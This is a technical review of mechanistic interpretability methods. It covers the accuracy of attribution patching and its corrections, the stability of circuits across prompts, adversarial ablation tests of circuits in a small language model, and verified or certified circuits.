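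As a general warning sign, the score catches most bad estimates but also flags many good ones. In Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang counted an estimate as bad if its relative error exceeded 50%. A score above 0.3 flagged 89% of the bad estimates (recall), but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad (precision). This cut-off flagged 40% of the components in that test and 7% in another analysis of the same model, so it is hard to predict how many components will need checking. The score did much better when they excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects, where a ratio is least meaningful.

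More accurate estimates also improved circuits on the MIB benchmark. In five of six combinations of model and task, the five-step correction beat both EAP and EAP-IG with blended inputs on both of the benchmark's measures. On the name task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, its circuit-model distance was 0.018, far better than the 0.49 that real patching of each edge had scored in the original benchmark. A good approximation of patching should not beat patching itself by so much, which makes it more likely that, as Mueller and colleagues had suggested, they ran real patching on too few examples.

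### Whether the correction is cheaper than patching

Zhang and Wang propose estimating every component's effect, flagging the components with high reliability scores and correcting only those. In GPT-2, this gave 97% of the benefit of correcting every component, with 28% of the compute. However, the reliability score is the size of the one-step correction divided by the estimate, so computing the score requires computing that correction. Flagging components therefore saves compute only if the flagged ones then get a correction that takes more compute, such as a five-step one.

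Another option is to patch the flagged components, which takes one forward pass each. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, a separate correction for one component takes about as much as five forward passes and gives only an approximation. Zhang and Wang note that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task on Llama-3.1-8B, because ten steps for each of 1,024 heads require 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Patching all 1,024 heads would take 1,024 forward passes per prompt.

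The correction can take less compute than patching only if one calculation covers many components. Zhang and Wang describe a version that computes the Hessian-vector product for all the components together, then takes each component's share from the result. But each share then includes interactions with other components. For example, suppose *y* = *ab*, and both *a* and *b* are changed from 1 to 0. The plain estimate for *a* alone is −1, which is exact because *y* is linear in *a*. The joint calculation adds 0.5 for the interaction with *b*, which changes the estimate to −0.5.

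These interactions can be very large. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that in Qwen3-8B, with all 1,152 heads included, the combined size of a head's interactions was typically 77 times that of its own curvature. We therefore can't assume that a joint calculation is as accurate as separate ones.

The methods were also timed on the same hardware. The next table is for the name task in Gemma-2-9B, where each layer has 14,336 neurons. The reported error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute effects. The derivative-based methods correct only the 256 neurons with the largest estimates.

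| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.29 |
| Patching the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.61 |
| One-step correction | 1.32% | 18.69 |
| Five-step correction | 1.31% | 169.23 |
| Integrated gradients, 8 points | 1.31% | 147.10 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.69 |
| Patching every neuron | 0% | 125.24 |

Applying the five-step correction to 256 neurons took longer than patching all 14,336. This result is more credible because two of the three researchers had developed the correction. The times depend on the implementation and on how many patches run together, but they are strong evidence against correcting neurons separately when patching them is possible.

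### Learning from a few exact measurements

Zhang and colleagues' method, Guided-AP, patches some neurons to correct the estimates for the others. It relies on many of the errors on a given prompt having the same sign. The researcher patches 64 neurons chosen to represent both large and small estimates, finds the median error and adds it to the estimate for every unpatched neuron. If the errors in a sample of five were −0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, the method would add 0.02. The researcher also patches another 192 neurons with the largest estimates, which then need no correction.

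On three tasks in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26% compared with using the same time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the remaining estimates got worse in eight of nine settings.

How much time this saves depends on the accuracy required. On the name task, Guided-AP took 2.08 seconds per layer to get the error below 1%, while patching the components with the largest estimates took 16.37. On a subject-verb agreement task, patching 32 neurons was enough and took 0.43 seconds, compared with 1.25 for Guided-AP. On factual completion, Guided-AP didn't get the error below 1%.

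A second version estimates each attention head's typical error from 50 prompts and uses it to correct the estimates on later prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error in the heads' estimated average effects by 75 to 79% without patching the new prompts. But on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B it increased the error by 52%, probably because the heads had been patched mainly when their estimates were large. Where the correction helped, it would take roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as the initial measurements used.

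On single prompts, patching the neurons with the largest estimates already found nearly all of the ten most important ones, and Guided-AP mostly improved the many smaller estimates, so neither version is mainly a way to find missed components.

### Corrections with a different aim

Some methods change the gradient to estimate something other than the effect of a single replacement. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) introduced GIM (gradient interaction modifications) to estimate what happens when several interacting components change together.

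Their main example is redundancy within one attention head. Suppose three positions have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0. The head outputs 1. If a researcher suppresses the first position's score, softmax moves its weight to the second position, and the output stays at 1. Suppressing the first two scores together moves the weight to the third position and the output falls to 0. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair, and show that it makes the slope for each score vanish:

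slope for score *j* = *s*ⱼ × Σₖ *s*ₖ(*g*ⱼ − *g*ₖ)

Here *s* is the attention weight and *g* is the slope of the output with respect to that weight. The first two positions have the same *g*, so their difference is zero, and the third has no weight. GIM recalculates the softmax at a higher temperature, which evens out the weights, and uses the result only in the backward pass. If the weights became 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the formula would give the first score a slope of 0.4 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.08.

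GIM makes two other changes. It treats the size of the residual stream as a constant in LayerNorm, and it halves gradients where two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied together. Edin and colleagues illustrate the halving with an input *X* = 3 that is multiplied by 4 to give a query and by 5 to give a key. The product of query and key is 12 × 15 = 180, so setting *X* to zero reduces it by 180. The first-order estimate of this reduction is 360, because it includes the full effect through the query and the full effect through the key. Halving the estimate gives the right answer, but only when *X* is removed completely. If *X* falls to 2.9, the product falls by 11.8, while the ordinary estimate is 12 and the halved one is 6.

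The slope of zero in the attention example matches the result of single patching, since patching either score alone has no effect. By that standard, a score of 0.08 would be an error, which helps explain why GIM did worse than attribution patching on 12 of the 13 model-task combinations in Zhang and Wang's tests. GIM did better in their smaller comparison on Pythia-410M, so the size of its disadvantage is uncertain. Edin and colleagues report that GIM achieved the best results to date in finding circuits on MIB, where the final test replaces many edges together.

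RelP (relevance patching) and EAP-GP also aim at better circuits. RelP replaces gradients with coefficients that pass a component's relevance backwards through the network, and EAP-GP tries to reduce the effect of saturation on edge scores. Zhang and Wang cite both as making circuits more faithful, but GIM's results show that this is different from estimating each component's effect accurately. EAP-IG also belongs with these methods because it moves all the activations together, unlike the integrated gradients in the tables above.

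### Variation between inputs

An edge's effect on one prompt, even when measured exactly, may be a poor guide to its effect on another. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, patched every edge of GPT-2 small on individual prompts from the same task. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. With EAP, which estimates the effect from gradients, it was often larger than the mean. Some of the variation therefore comes from real differences between prompts, and the gradient estimate adds more.

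Averaging over prompts reduces this variation. With 100 independent prompts, the average has an uncertainty of 5% if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10% if it equals the mean. But averaging doesn't remove errors that recur in the same direction, and Zhang and colleagues found that after averaging over prompts, the errors for different heads still mostly had the same sign.

Small changes in the scores can still produce very different circuits, because each edge is either included or left out. Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts 100 times and searched for a circuit with EAP-IG each time. They compared pairs of circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.56 across their models and tasks. At that value, two circuits of 100 edges share about 72. Circuits were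 more stable when the prompts were new ones from the same generator (0.79) or paraphrases (0.80). Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

The method's settings matter even more. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on the task of completing a year, one version of EAP-IG found a circuit of 28 edges and another found one of 10. The two circuits shared only three edges, which gives an index of 0.086. Some of the circuits in this comparison were poor explanations of the model. Those for the name task had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs. Their instability may be weak evidence about larger circuits that reproduce the behaviour well.

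### What the error rates take for granted

Ranking components by the size of their weight gradients can give worse results than attribution patching. This score doesn't multiply the gradient by the change that a patch would make. In networks trained from up to ten random starting points, its rank correlation with the effect of ablation was 0.72 for reversing a sequence and 0.27 for sorting one, and it fell to −0.18 in some individual networks. The score ranked components in early layers too high and those in late layers too low.

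Ablating the overvalued components one at a time had little effect, but ablating them together did 14 times as much damage as expected from the separate results. Their high gradient scores therefore overestimated the effect of ablating each component alone, but may have correctly reflected the network's reliance on them as a group.

The error rates for attribution patching and its corrections share a limitation because they all use the effect of patching one component at a time as the correct value. By that standard, two interchangeable components should both score zero, so a method that credits them has a large error. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that accurate scores for individual components don't guarantee a circuit that works when many components change together. A perfect correction could even hide redundancy, because Nanda saw plain attribution patching give high scores to some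 fully backed-up heads, and the correction would reduce those scores to zero.

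## How many ablations a claim of unimportance must survive

Evidence that part of a network is unimportant usually comes from one pattern of ablation, such as replacing that part alone or replacing everything outside a circuit at once. Ablatability also requires the output to survive all the patterns in between. Bushnaq and colleagues found that these intermediate patterns led to a different conclusion in two case studies on their small language model, so the extra requirement can matter.

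### Finding the subcomponents behind one prediction

VPD gives a subcomponent a high score if the model needs it for any of its predictions in a text, so even a short prompt has hundreds of important subcomponents. To explain a single prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues fit a new set of scores to that prediction alone. They freeze the subcomponents and start from the scores that VPD's predictor gives for the prompt. Any subcomponent with a score of zero keeps it. Gradient descent then adjusts the other scores directly to minimise:

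loss = ½ × (error under random masks) + ½ × (error under adversarial masks) + λ × Σ *g*ᵖ

The error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the masked model gives to one chosen word at one position. The last term is the usual penalty on importance, weighted by λ. The subcomponents whose *g* is still above zero at the end form the circuit for that prediction.

The adversary takes four steps per update and controls only the subcomponents whose *g* was above zero at the start. The thousands of inactive subcomponents get random masks, because with a single prompt, an unrestricted adversary could tune its masks to tiny accidental effects in all of them.

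These new scores measure something slightly different from the original ones. The definition of ablatability requires the output to stay the same, but this error falls whenever the chosen word becomes more likely. A circuit that raises the word's probability from 0.6 to 1 therefore has a lower error than one that reproduces the model's output exactly. Bushnaq and colleagues also describe a version that uses KL divergence and would penalise changes in either direction, but their case studies use the probability of the chosen word.

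For comparison, they fitted circuits with every mask set equal to *g*. In this weaker joint test, everything outside the circuit is absent and nothing varies.

### Six subcomponents or 150

In the first case study, the model is given "The princess lost" and assigns the next word, "her", a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found three circuits for this prediction by using different masks during fitting. The last three columns of the table give the probability of "her" when they ran each circuit with different masks.

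| Masks during fitting | Subcomponents | Masks equal to *g* | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to *g* | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random | 14 | – | – | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The circuit of six is easy to interpret. Four of its subcomponents use attention in layer 3 to carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost". The other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. Removing one of the attention subcomponents from the original model changes its top prediction to "his", so this part of the explanation also holds in the original model. With everything else removed, the six also predict "her" for "The lady lost her crown", although random masks cut the probability of "her" in that sentence to 0.275.

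The circuit wrongly implies that the other subcomponents are unimportant. If they were, no combination of them could affect the prediction, but the adversary found combinations that almost eliminate it. Random masks did not reveal this on the original prompt, where they made "her" more likely than removing all the other subcomponents did. A researcher who tested the circuit only with random masks would therefore have called it robust.

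Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six subcomponents don't suppress other pathways that would predict different words. When everything else is absent, there is nothing to suppress. Suppose, for example, that only two words are possible. A circuit adds 3 to the logit of "her", another part of the network adds 6 to the logit of "his", and a suppressor subtracts 6 from the logit of "his".

| Parts in place | Logit of "her" | Logit of "his" | Probability of "her" |
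|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Circuit only | 3 | 0 | 0.95 |
| All except the suppressor | 3 | 6 | 0.05 |

The circuit passes the joint test perfectly, but the model's prediction depends on the suppressor. If the two other parts have random masks between 0 and 1, "her" stays ahead in 87.5% of draws. This is the same cancellation as in 5 + *a* − *b*, and it could easily arise in a language model, where many pathways have opposing effects on the next word.

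The same analysis of "The prince lost his crown" gave similar results. The model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. The circuit fitted against an adversary had 160 subcomponents and gave "his" a probability of 0.383 under adversarial masks. Of the 150 subcomponents in the princess circuit, 95 also appeared in this one at the same positions. Six subcomponents were again enough with everything else removed, but they were not robust. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt with the prince's six subcomponents, the model predicted "his", which suggests that it defaults to the male pronoun unless the text contradicts it.

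The gap between 6 and 150 subcomponents overstates the adversary's effect, because the penalty on importance also differed. Its weight λ was 1 for the circuit of six and 0.09 for the circuit of 150, and a heavier penalty removes more subcomponents. The bracket example below used much closer weights, 0.1 and 0.05, and still gave 14 subcomponents without an adversary and 158 with one. The penalty therefore probably explains only part of the gap between 6 and 150.

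The 150-subcomponent circuit isn't a complete account either. The model's own probability was 0.586. Adversarial masks reduced the circuit's to 0.443 in only four steps, and a longer search might well reduce it further. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit misses some of the relevant computation, and they traced only its strongest pathways. They infer that all 150 subcomponents probably play some role, because the penalty would otherwise have removed them. That is reasonable but not certain, since a penalty that is too weak can also leave a score above zero.

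### Closing a bracket

In the second case study, the prompt is "< u , v >", and the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547 after "v". This requires carrying information about the open bracket forward to the position of "v". Bushnaq and colleagues found a circuit of 158 subcomponents when they fitted it against an adversary, and one of 14 when they set the masks equal to *g*. The smaller circuit predicts ">" when everything else is absent but fails completely under adversarial masks.

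Both circuits contain the two MLP subcomponents, one in layer 2 and one in layer 3, that most strongly promote ">". Removing one of them from the original model lowers the probability of ">" to 0.158, removing the other lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. With both removed, the model predicts other closing symbols, such as ")", so it apparently still represents that a bracket is open but not which kind.

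Comparing circuits under adversarial masks is partly circular, because a circuit optimised against an adversary will do better against one. The original model provides a standard that neither circuit was fitted to meet. Bushnaq and colleagues took the five layer 1 attention output subcomponents that the large circuit includes at "v" and removed them from the original model. They then removed the same five from the large circuit and ran it with two kinds of mask.

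| Network without the five subcomponents | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.015 |
| Circuit of 158, adversarial masks | 0.021 |
| Circuit of 158, masks equal to *g* | about 1.000 |

The original model needs these subcomponents. Without them, its top prediction is that the text has ended, with a probability of only 0.056. But a researcher who ran the circuit with masks equal to *g* would conclude that layer 1 attention doesn't matter. The small circuit can lead to the same mistake, because the route that Bushnaq and colleagues trace through it runs from the open bracket through the layer 0 MLP and layer 2 attention to the later MLPs, and includes nothing from layer 1.

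The close match between 0.015 and 0.021 is weaker evidence than it looks, because an adversary lowers the probability of ">" even when the five subcomponents are present, and the paper doesn't give the circuit's probability under adversarial masks before their removal. The failure in the last row is more informative, because a circuit that keeps its prediction without parts the model needs can't describe the model faithfully.

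An ordinary ablation of a few subcomponents in an otherwise intact network settles this question. Ablatability is meant to improve on this kind of test, which can't rule out a dependence when the output stays the same. The test can still settle the question here because a single removal that changes the output proves a dependence.

Removing attention outputs from the other layers gave more varied results. The large circuit includes 14 of them at "v" in layer 2. Removing these from the original model lowers the probability of ">" to 0.02 and raises that of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279, so layer 2 attention seems to carry the information about which kind of bracket is open. The circuit also includes three attention outputs in layer 3, but removing two of them lowers the probability of ">" only from 0.547 to 0.498. They may be backups that matter when other parts are missing, or the adversarial test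 may be too strict.

Bushnaq and colleagues believe that the same problem affects much of the research on circuits, because most methods choose components without an adversary. The problem can arise wherever components are tested jointly, since a joint test doesn't detect a missing suppressor. But they tested only a few short prompts in one small model, and their circuits are made of subcomponents rather than the heads and neurons that most researchers use. Many researchers also claim only that a circuit is sufficient to reproduce a behaviour when everything outside it has reference values, and an adversary that uses other values doesn't refute that.

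### Whether the test can be too strict

VPD's decomposition of the whole model fails badly by the strict definition. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the original and masked models after adversarial searches of different lengths. For comparison, random masks gave a divergence of 0.24.

| Steps in the adversary's search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
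| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8 (the natural logarithm of 50,277). At 160 steps, the masked model is far worse than that, because it gives almost no probability to the tokens that the original model favours. All the damage comes from removing subcomponents that VPD scores as wholly or partly unimportant. At 20 steps the damage is milder, and the text that the masked model generates is not complete nonsense.

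Bushnaq and colleagues think better methods could reduce this weakness, but they argue that complete robustness would be the wrong goal. They base this on a theoretical case in which a network holds more small circuits than it has neurons. Only a few circuits are active on any input, but each inactive one adds a little interference to the output. These contributions are unrelated to one another, so they mostly cancel. An adversary can undo the cancellation by removing only the circuits whose contributions are negative.

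Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each add either 0.001 or −0.001 to an output, in equal numbers. Their total is 0 in the intact network. With random masks it is typically about 0.03, but if the adversary removes all the negative contributions, the total is 5. With a tolerance of 0.1, the strict definition lets only 100 positive and 100 negative contributions be removed. If a penalty favours all-or-nothing scores, the other 9,800 circuits would need *g* = 1. Almost all the circuits would then count as important on every input, and the description would be too long to be useful.

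When VPD evaluates a decomposition, it limits this problem by making the adversary use the same value of *r* for a subcomponent across many texts. A contribution that happens to be negative on one text may be positive on another, so masks tuned to the noise in one text should do little harm on others. A systematic flaw should still show up on many texts with the same masks.

The high divergences in the table came from this restricted adversary, which had to share its choices across 128 texts, so interference on individual texts is a less convincing explanation for them. Interference may still contribute, because the adversary chooses at least 39,000 values and a long search could tune them to a particular batch. Applying the final masks to new texts would help to distinguish interference from systematic errors in the scores, which would be present if the damage carried over.

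#### Robustness to the ablations that people perform

Bushnaq and colleagues propose that a decomposition should be robust to the ablations someone is likely to perform, on the inputs they care about. For example, someone might try to erase a model's knowledge of biology by removing the subcomponents that are important only in texts about biology. The edited model should then behave as before on other texts. This set of removals is very unlikely to match the interference on some unrelated text, and if it did, the model would behave unexpectedly on that text and few others. The shared masks are meant to find flaws that affect many texts, which would be much more serious.

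The standard also helps in choosing which masks to test if the goal is to combine explanations of single inputs into broader ones. Combining them requires the output on one input to stay the same when one adds the subcomponents important on another. The definition covers many more combinations than these. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest directing the adversary towards such combinations in future, using the subcomponents important on other texts in the same batch. They say they don't yet know how much robustness is enough for explanations to combine correctly.

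Bushnaq and colleagues ran one editing experiment, which gives a first indication of how well the scores work in practice. They chose a subcomponent that is important after the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, and changed its output vector so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. They compared the side effects with those of LoRA, which trains a small adjustment to a weight matrix. LoRA did better with 947 training examples. With 10, it did better on the text around the emoticons but had worse side effects across the whole dataset. They call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have dedicated subcomponents. The experiment shows that an edit based on the scores can work, but not how often such edits fail.

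A practical standard has the disadvantage of depending on the user's plans. The same decomposition might be robust enough for one narrow edit but not for a claim about everything the model computes. A safety argument that a component never affects some behaviour is closer to the broad claim, since it covers inputs and circumstances that nobody has listed in advance.

#### Graded importance

The interference example would also be less troublesome if graded cut-offs replaced near-binary scores, as in the proposal described earlier. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that the inactive circuits in that example are slightly involved in producing the output. A description that omits them is not completely faithful, but it is much shorter and predicts the network's behaviour in nearly all cases. With graded cut-offs, the circuits that add only interference would enter the description last, and a researcher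 could stop before reaching them.

This would make the trade-off between length and accuracy explicit, but it would leave open which ablations the description has to survive. In the interference example, the error from leaving out the 10,000 circuits is zero if one removes them all together, about 0.03 with random masks and 5 with adversarially chosen ones. A researcher would still have to choose one of these figures as the measure of accuracy.

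#### Networks unlike the original

Another objection is that a heavily masked network is too different from the original to be informative about it. At an average position, VPD can partly or completely remove nearly all the subcomponents, and the model wasn't trained to work with the resulting weights. As with zero ablation, this can cause activations that no text would produce.

A mask can damage the output either by removing a function or by putting the rest of the network in a strange state, and these can be hard to tell apart. For example, removing one of the three layer 3 attention subcomponents in the bracket circuit essentially destroys the prediction of ">". Bushnaq and colleagues think this is because the subcomponent sets the typical size of activations for many later subcomponents, not because it does anything specific to brackets. The network does need it, so *g* = 1 is correct,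 but the score doesn't distinguish it from a subcomponent that detects brackets.

The objection is weaker when the claim is that a subcomponent is unused. If it did nothing on a given input, scaling it down would not change later activations, so the network would not enter a strange state. The problem comes from the many subcomponents with small effects. Removing one is harmless, but removing many together can move the network far from its normal state. The check on layer 1 attention avoids most of this problem because it changes only five subcomponents in an otherwise intact model.

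### Proofs, certificates and statistical tests

The tests so far rely on searches that may miss the worst ablation. Other researchers have sought guarantees about whole circuits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that a circuit's output stays close to the model's. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) guarantees that the choice of components doesn't change when someone slightly alters the examples used to find the circuit. The table compares both guarantees with VPD's adversarial test.

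| Method | What it establishes | What varies | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | No guarantee, only failure to find a harmful mask | Masks on unimportant subcomponents | Language model with 67 million parameters |
| *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* | The circuit's output stays within a set distance of the model's | Inputs in a small range, or the activations such inputs produce outside the circuit | Image classifiers common in verification research |
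| Anani and colleagues | A component stays in or out of the circuit | A limited number of examples in the dataset | ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ViT-B/16 and GPT-2 small |

#### Proving that a circuit matches the model

A neural network verifier is a program that bounds a network's output over a continuous range of inputs, without sampling them. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* describes how to apply one to a circuit by joining a copy of the circuit to the full model, treating the pair as a single network and using the verifier to bound the difference between their outputs.

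One version of the guarantee fixes the activations outside the circuit at constants and covers every input within a small distance of the chosen examples. The other, the patching robustness described earlier, instead varies these activations, always taking all of them from a single input. This is a much narrower set of interventions than VPD's, in which the adversary sets every mask separately. Patching robustness also answers part of the objection about strange states, because each component outside the circuit receives only values that the network can produce.

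The experiments used classifiers for small photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and images used to guide aircraft on the ground (TaxiNet). A greedy search removed neurons or filters one at a time as long as the circuit still passed the chosen test. All the circuits found with the verifier were patching-robust, and the table shows how many of those found with zero or mean ablation were too.

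| Dataset | Robust, zero ablation | Robust, mean ablation | Average size (zero, mean, verified) | Time to find a verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.1, 64.1, 65.6 | 90 minutes |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0, 19.2, 17.0 | 12 minutes |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 32.6, 33.4, 34.3 | 48 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8, 5.4, 5.4 | 3 minutes |

Circuits that pass one standard test often fail when the replacement values vary. This supports Bushnaq and colleagues' main point with a different method and different networks. Results were worse for varying inputs, where between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits chosen by sampling were robust.

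However, these verified circuits were about the same size as the others, whereas VPD's circuits grew from 6 to 150 subcomponents or from 14 to 158. A stricter test doesn't necessarily require a much larger circuit. Circuit size probably depends on how wide a range of interventions the circuit must survive, and the verifier's range was small. On MNIST, the verified circuits were smaller than those found with zero ablation, perhaps because replacing a value with zero does more damage than replacing it with any value in the verified range.

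Searches that took under a second with ordinary ablation took up to an hour and a half with the verifier, on classifiers far smaller than current language models. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* acknowledges that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

#### Adding and removing components

Adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it fail ordinary tests, because the new component may interfere with those already there, as the part that promotes "his" did in the earlier example. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that adding components never breaks a circuit that has both kinds of robustness, provided that the patching range includes the whole input range. The reason is that adding a component restores its real value, which the test has already covered as one of the possible replacements. VPD's strict definition has the same property, as explained earlier.

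The proof also assumes that the network could produce any mixture of activations from different permitted inputs. This is a strong assumption, because later activations depend on earlier ones.

When adding components never breaks a correct circuit, a simple search that removes components one at a time ends with a circuit from which one can't remove any component or group of components. Otherwise, the search can stop too early. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example of a network that outputs 1 if an odd number of its components are 1. Three of the components are *v*₁ = *x*₂, *v*₂ = *x*₁ and *v*₃ = *x*₁, and the correct output is *x*₂. The circuit of all three is correct because *v*₂ and *v*₃ cancel. Removing any one of them breaks it, so the search stops, although *v*₁ alone would be enough.

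Looking for the smallest circuit conflicts with how ablatability treats parts that cancel. A researcher who wants the smallest circuit can leave out both *v*₂ and *v*₃. But removing only one of them from the network gives the wrong output, so neither is ablatable. A smallest circuit is enough to do the task in isolation, whereas the scores in VPD show which parts must stay in place for the existing network to keep doing it.

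The same work expresses redundancy, which a list of scores can't, by defining a blocking set as a group of components whose removal makes every possible circuit fail. If adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, the smallest faithful circuit is the smallest set that contains at least one member of every blocking set. In the example of *y* = min(1, *a* + *b*) with *a* = *b* = 1, the parts *a* and *b* form a blocking set, so a circuit has to include at least one of them, and either is enough. Darwiche and Hirth's complete reasons express the same kind of choice for input features.

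Finding the blocking sets is slow because there are so many groups of components to test. The experiments tested groups of at most three. A network with 100 components has 161,700 groups of three, and one with 10,000 components has about 167 billion. The method can give a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit before it has found every blocking set, and in some runs the greedy search produced a circuit of exactly that size.

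#### Certifying the choice of components

Méloux and colleagues measured an instability in which small changes to the prompts produce a different circuit. Anani and colleagues address this with a method that works with any algorithm for finding circuits. It deletes each example from the dataset with probability *p*, runs the algorithm on what remains and repeats this many times. They certify a component as part of the circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the resulting circuits, and as outside the circuit if it is absent from more than a share τ. They leave all other components undecided.

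With a chosen level of statistical confidence, these decisions stay the same for any dataset within *r* edits of the original, where an edit adds, removes or swaps one example:

*r* = log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*, rounded down

With *p* = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, *r* is 5. Each run uses only about a tenth of the examples, and a component must appear in over 95% of the runs. With *p* = 0.5 and the same τ, *r* is 0, so the method must delete more than half of the examples to guarantee anything.

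Leaving out the undecided components made the circuits smaller and often more accurate. An image classifier's circuit for African crocodiles still included neurons that respond to teeth but no longer included one that responds to birds. On pictures unlike those used to find the circuits, certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate and used up to 41% fewer neurons. In GPT-2 small, with EAP-IG as the underlying algorithm, they used up to 80% fewer edges and were at least as accurate.

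The certificate covers changes to the dataset but not ablations. If an algorithm makes the same mistake on every sample of the data, the method certifies the mistake. In the example with *a* = *b* = 1, an algorithm that patches one part at a time would exclude both parts in every run, and the method would certify both as outside the circuit. Stability rules out circuits that depend on the particular sample of data, but it can't detect components that the underlying definition of importance misses.

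#### Testing circuits statistically

According to *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Shi and colleagues (2024) turned the claims that a circuit is faithful and minimal into formal hypothesis tests. Statistical testing only requires running the model, so it can be used on models that are too large for verification. Its conclusions are about the prompts and interventions the researcher samples, and the error can be low on average but very large in rare cases.

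Rare cases can decide whether a claim of unimportance holds. In the earlier example of ten interchangeable parts, a test with 10,000 random draws would miss the redundancy more than 99% of the time, but removing all ten parts together would reveal it in a single run.
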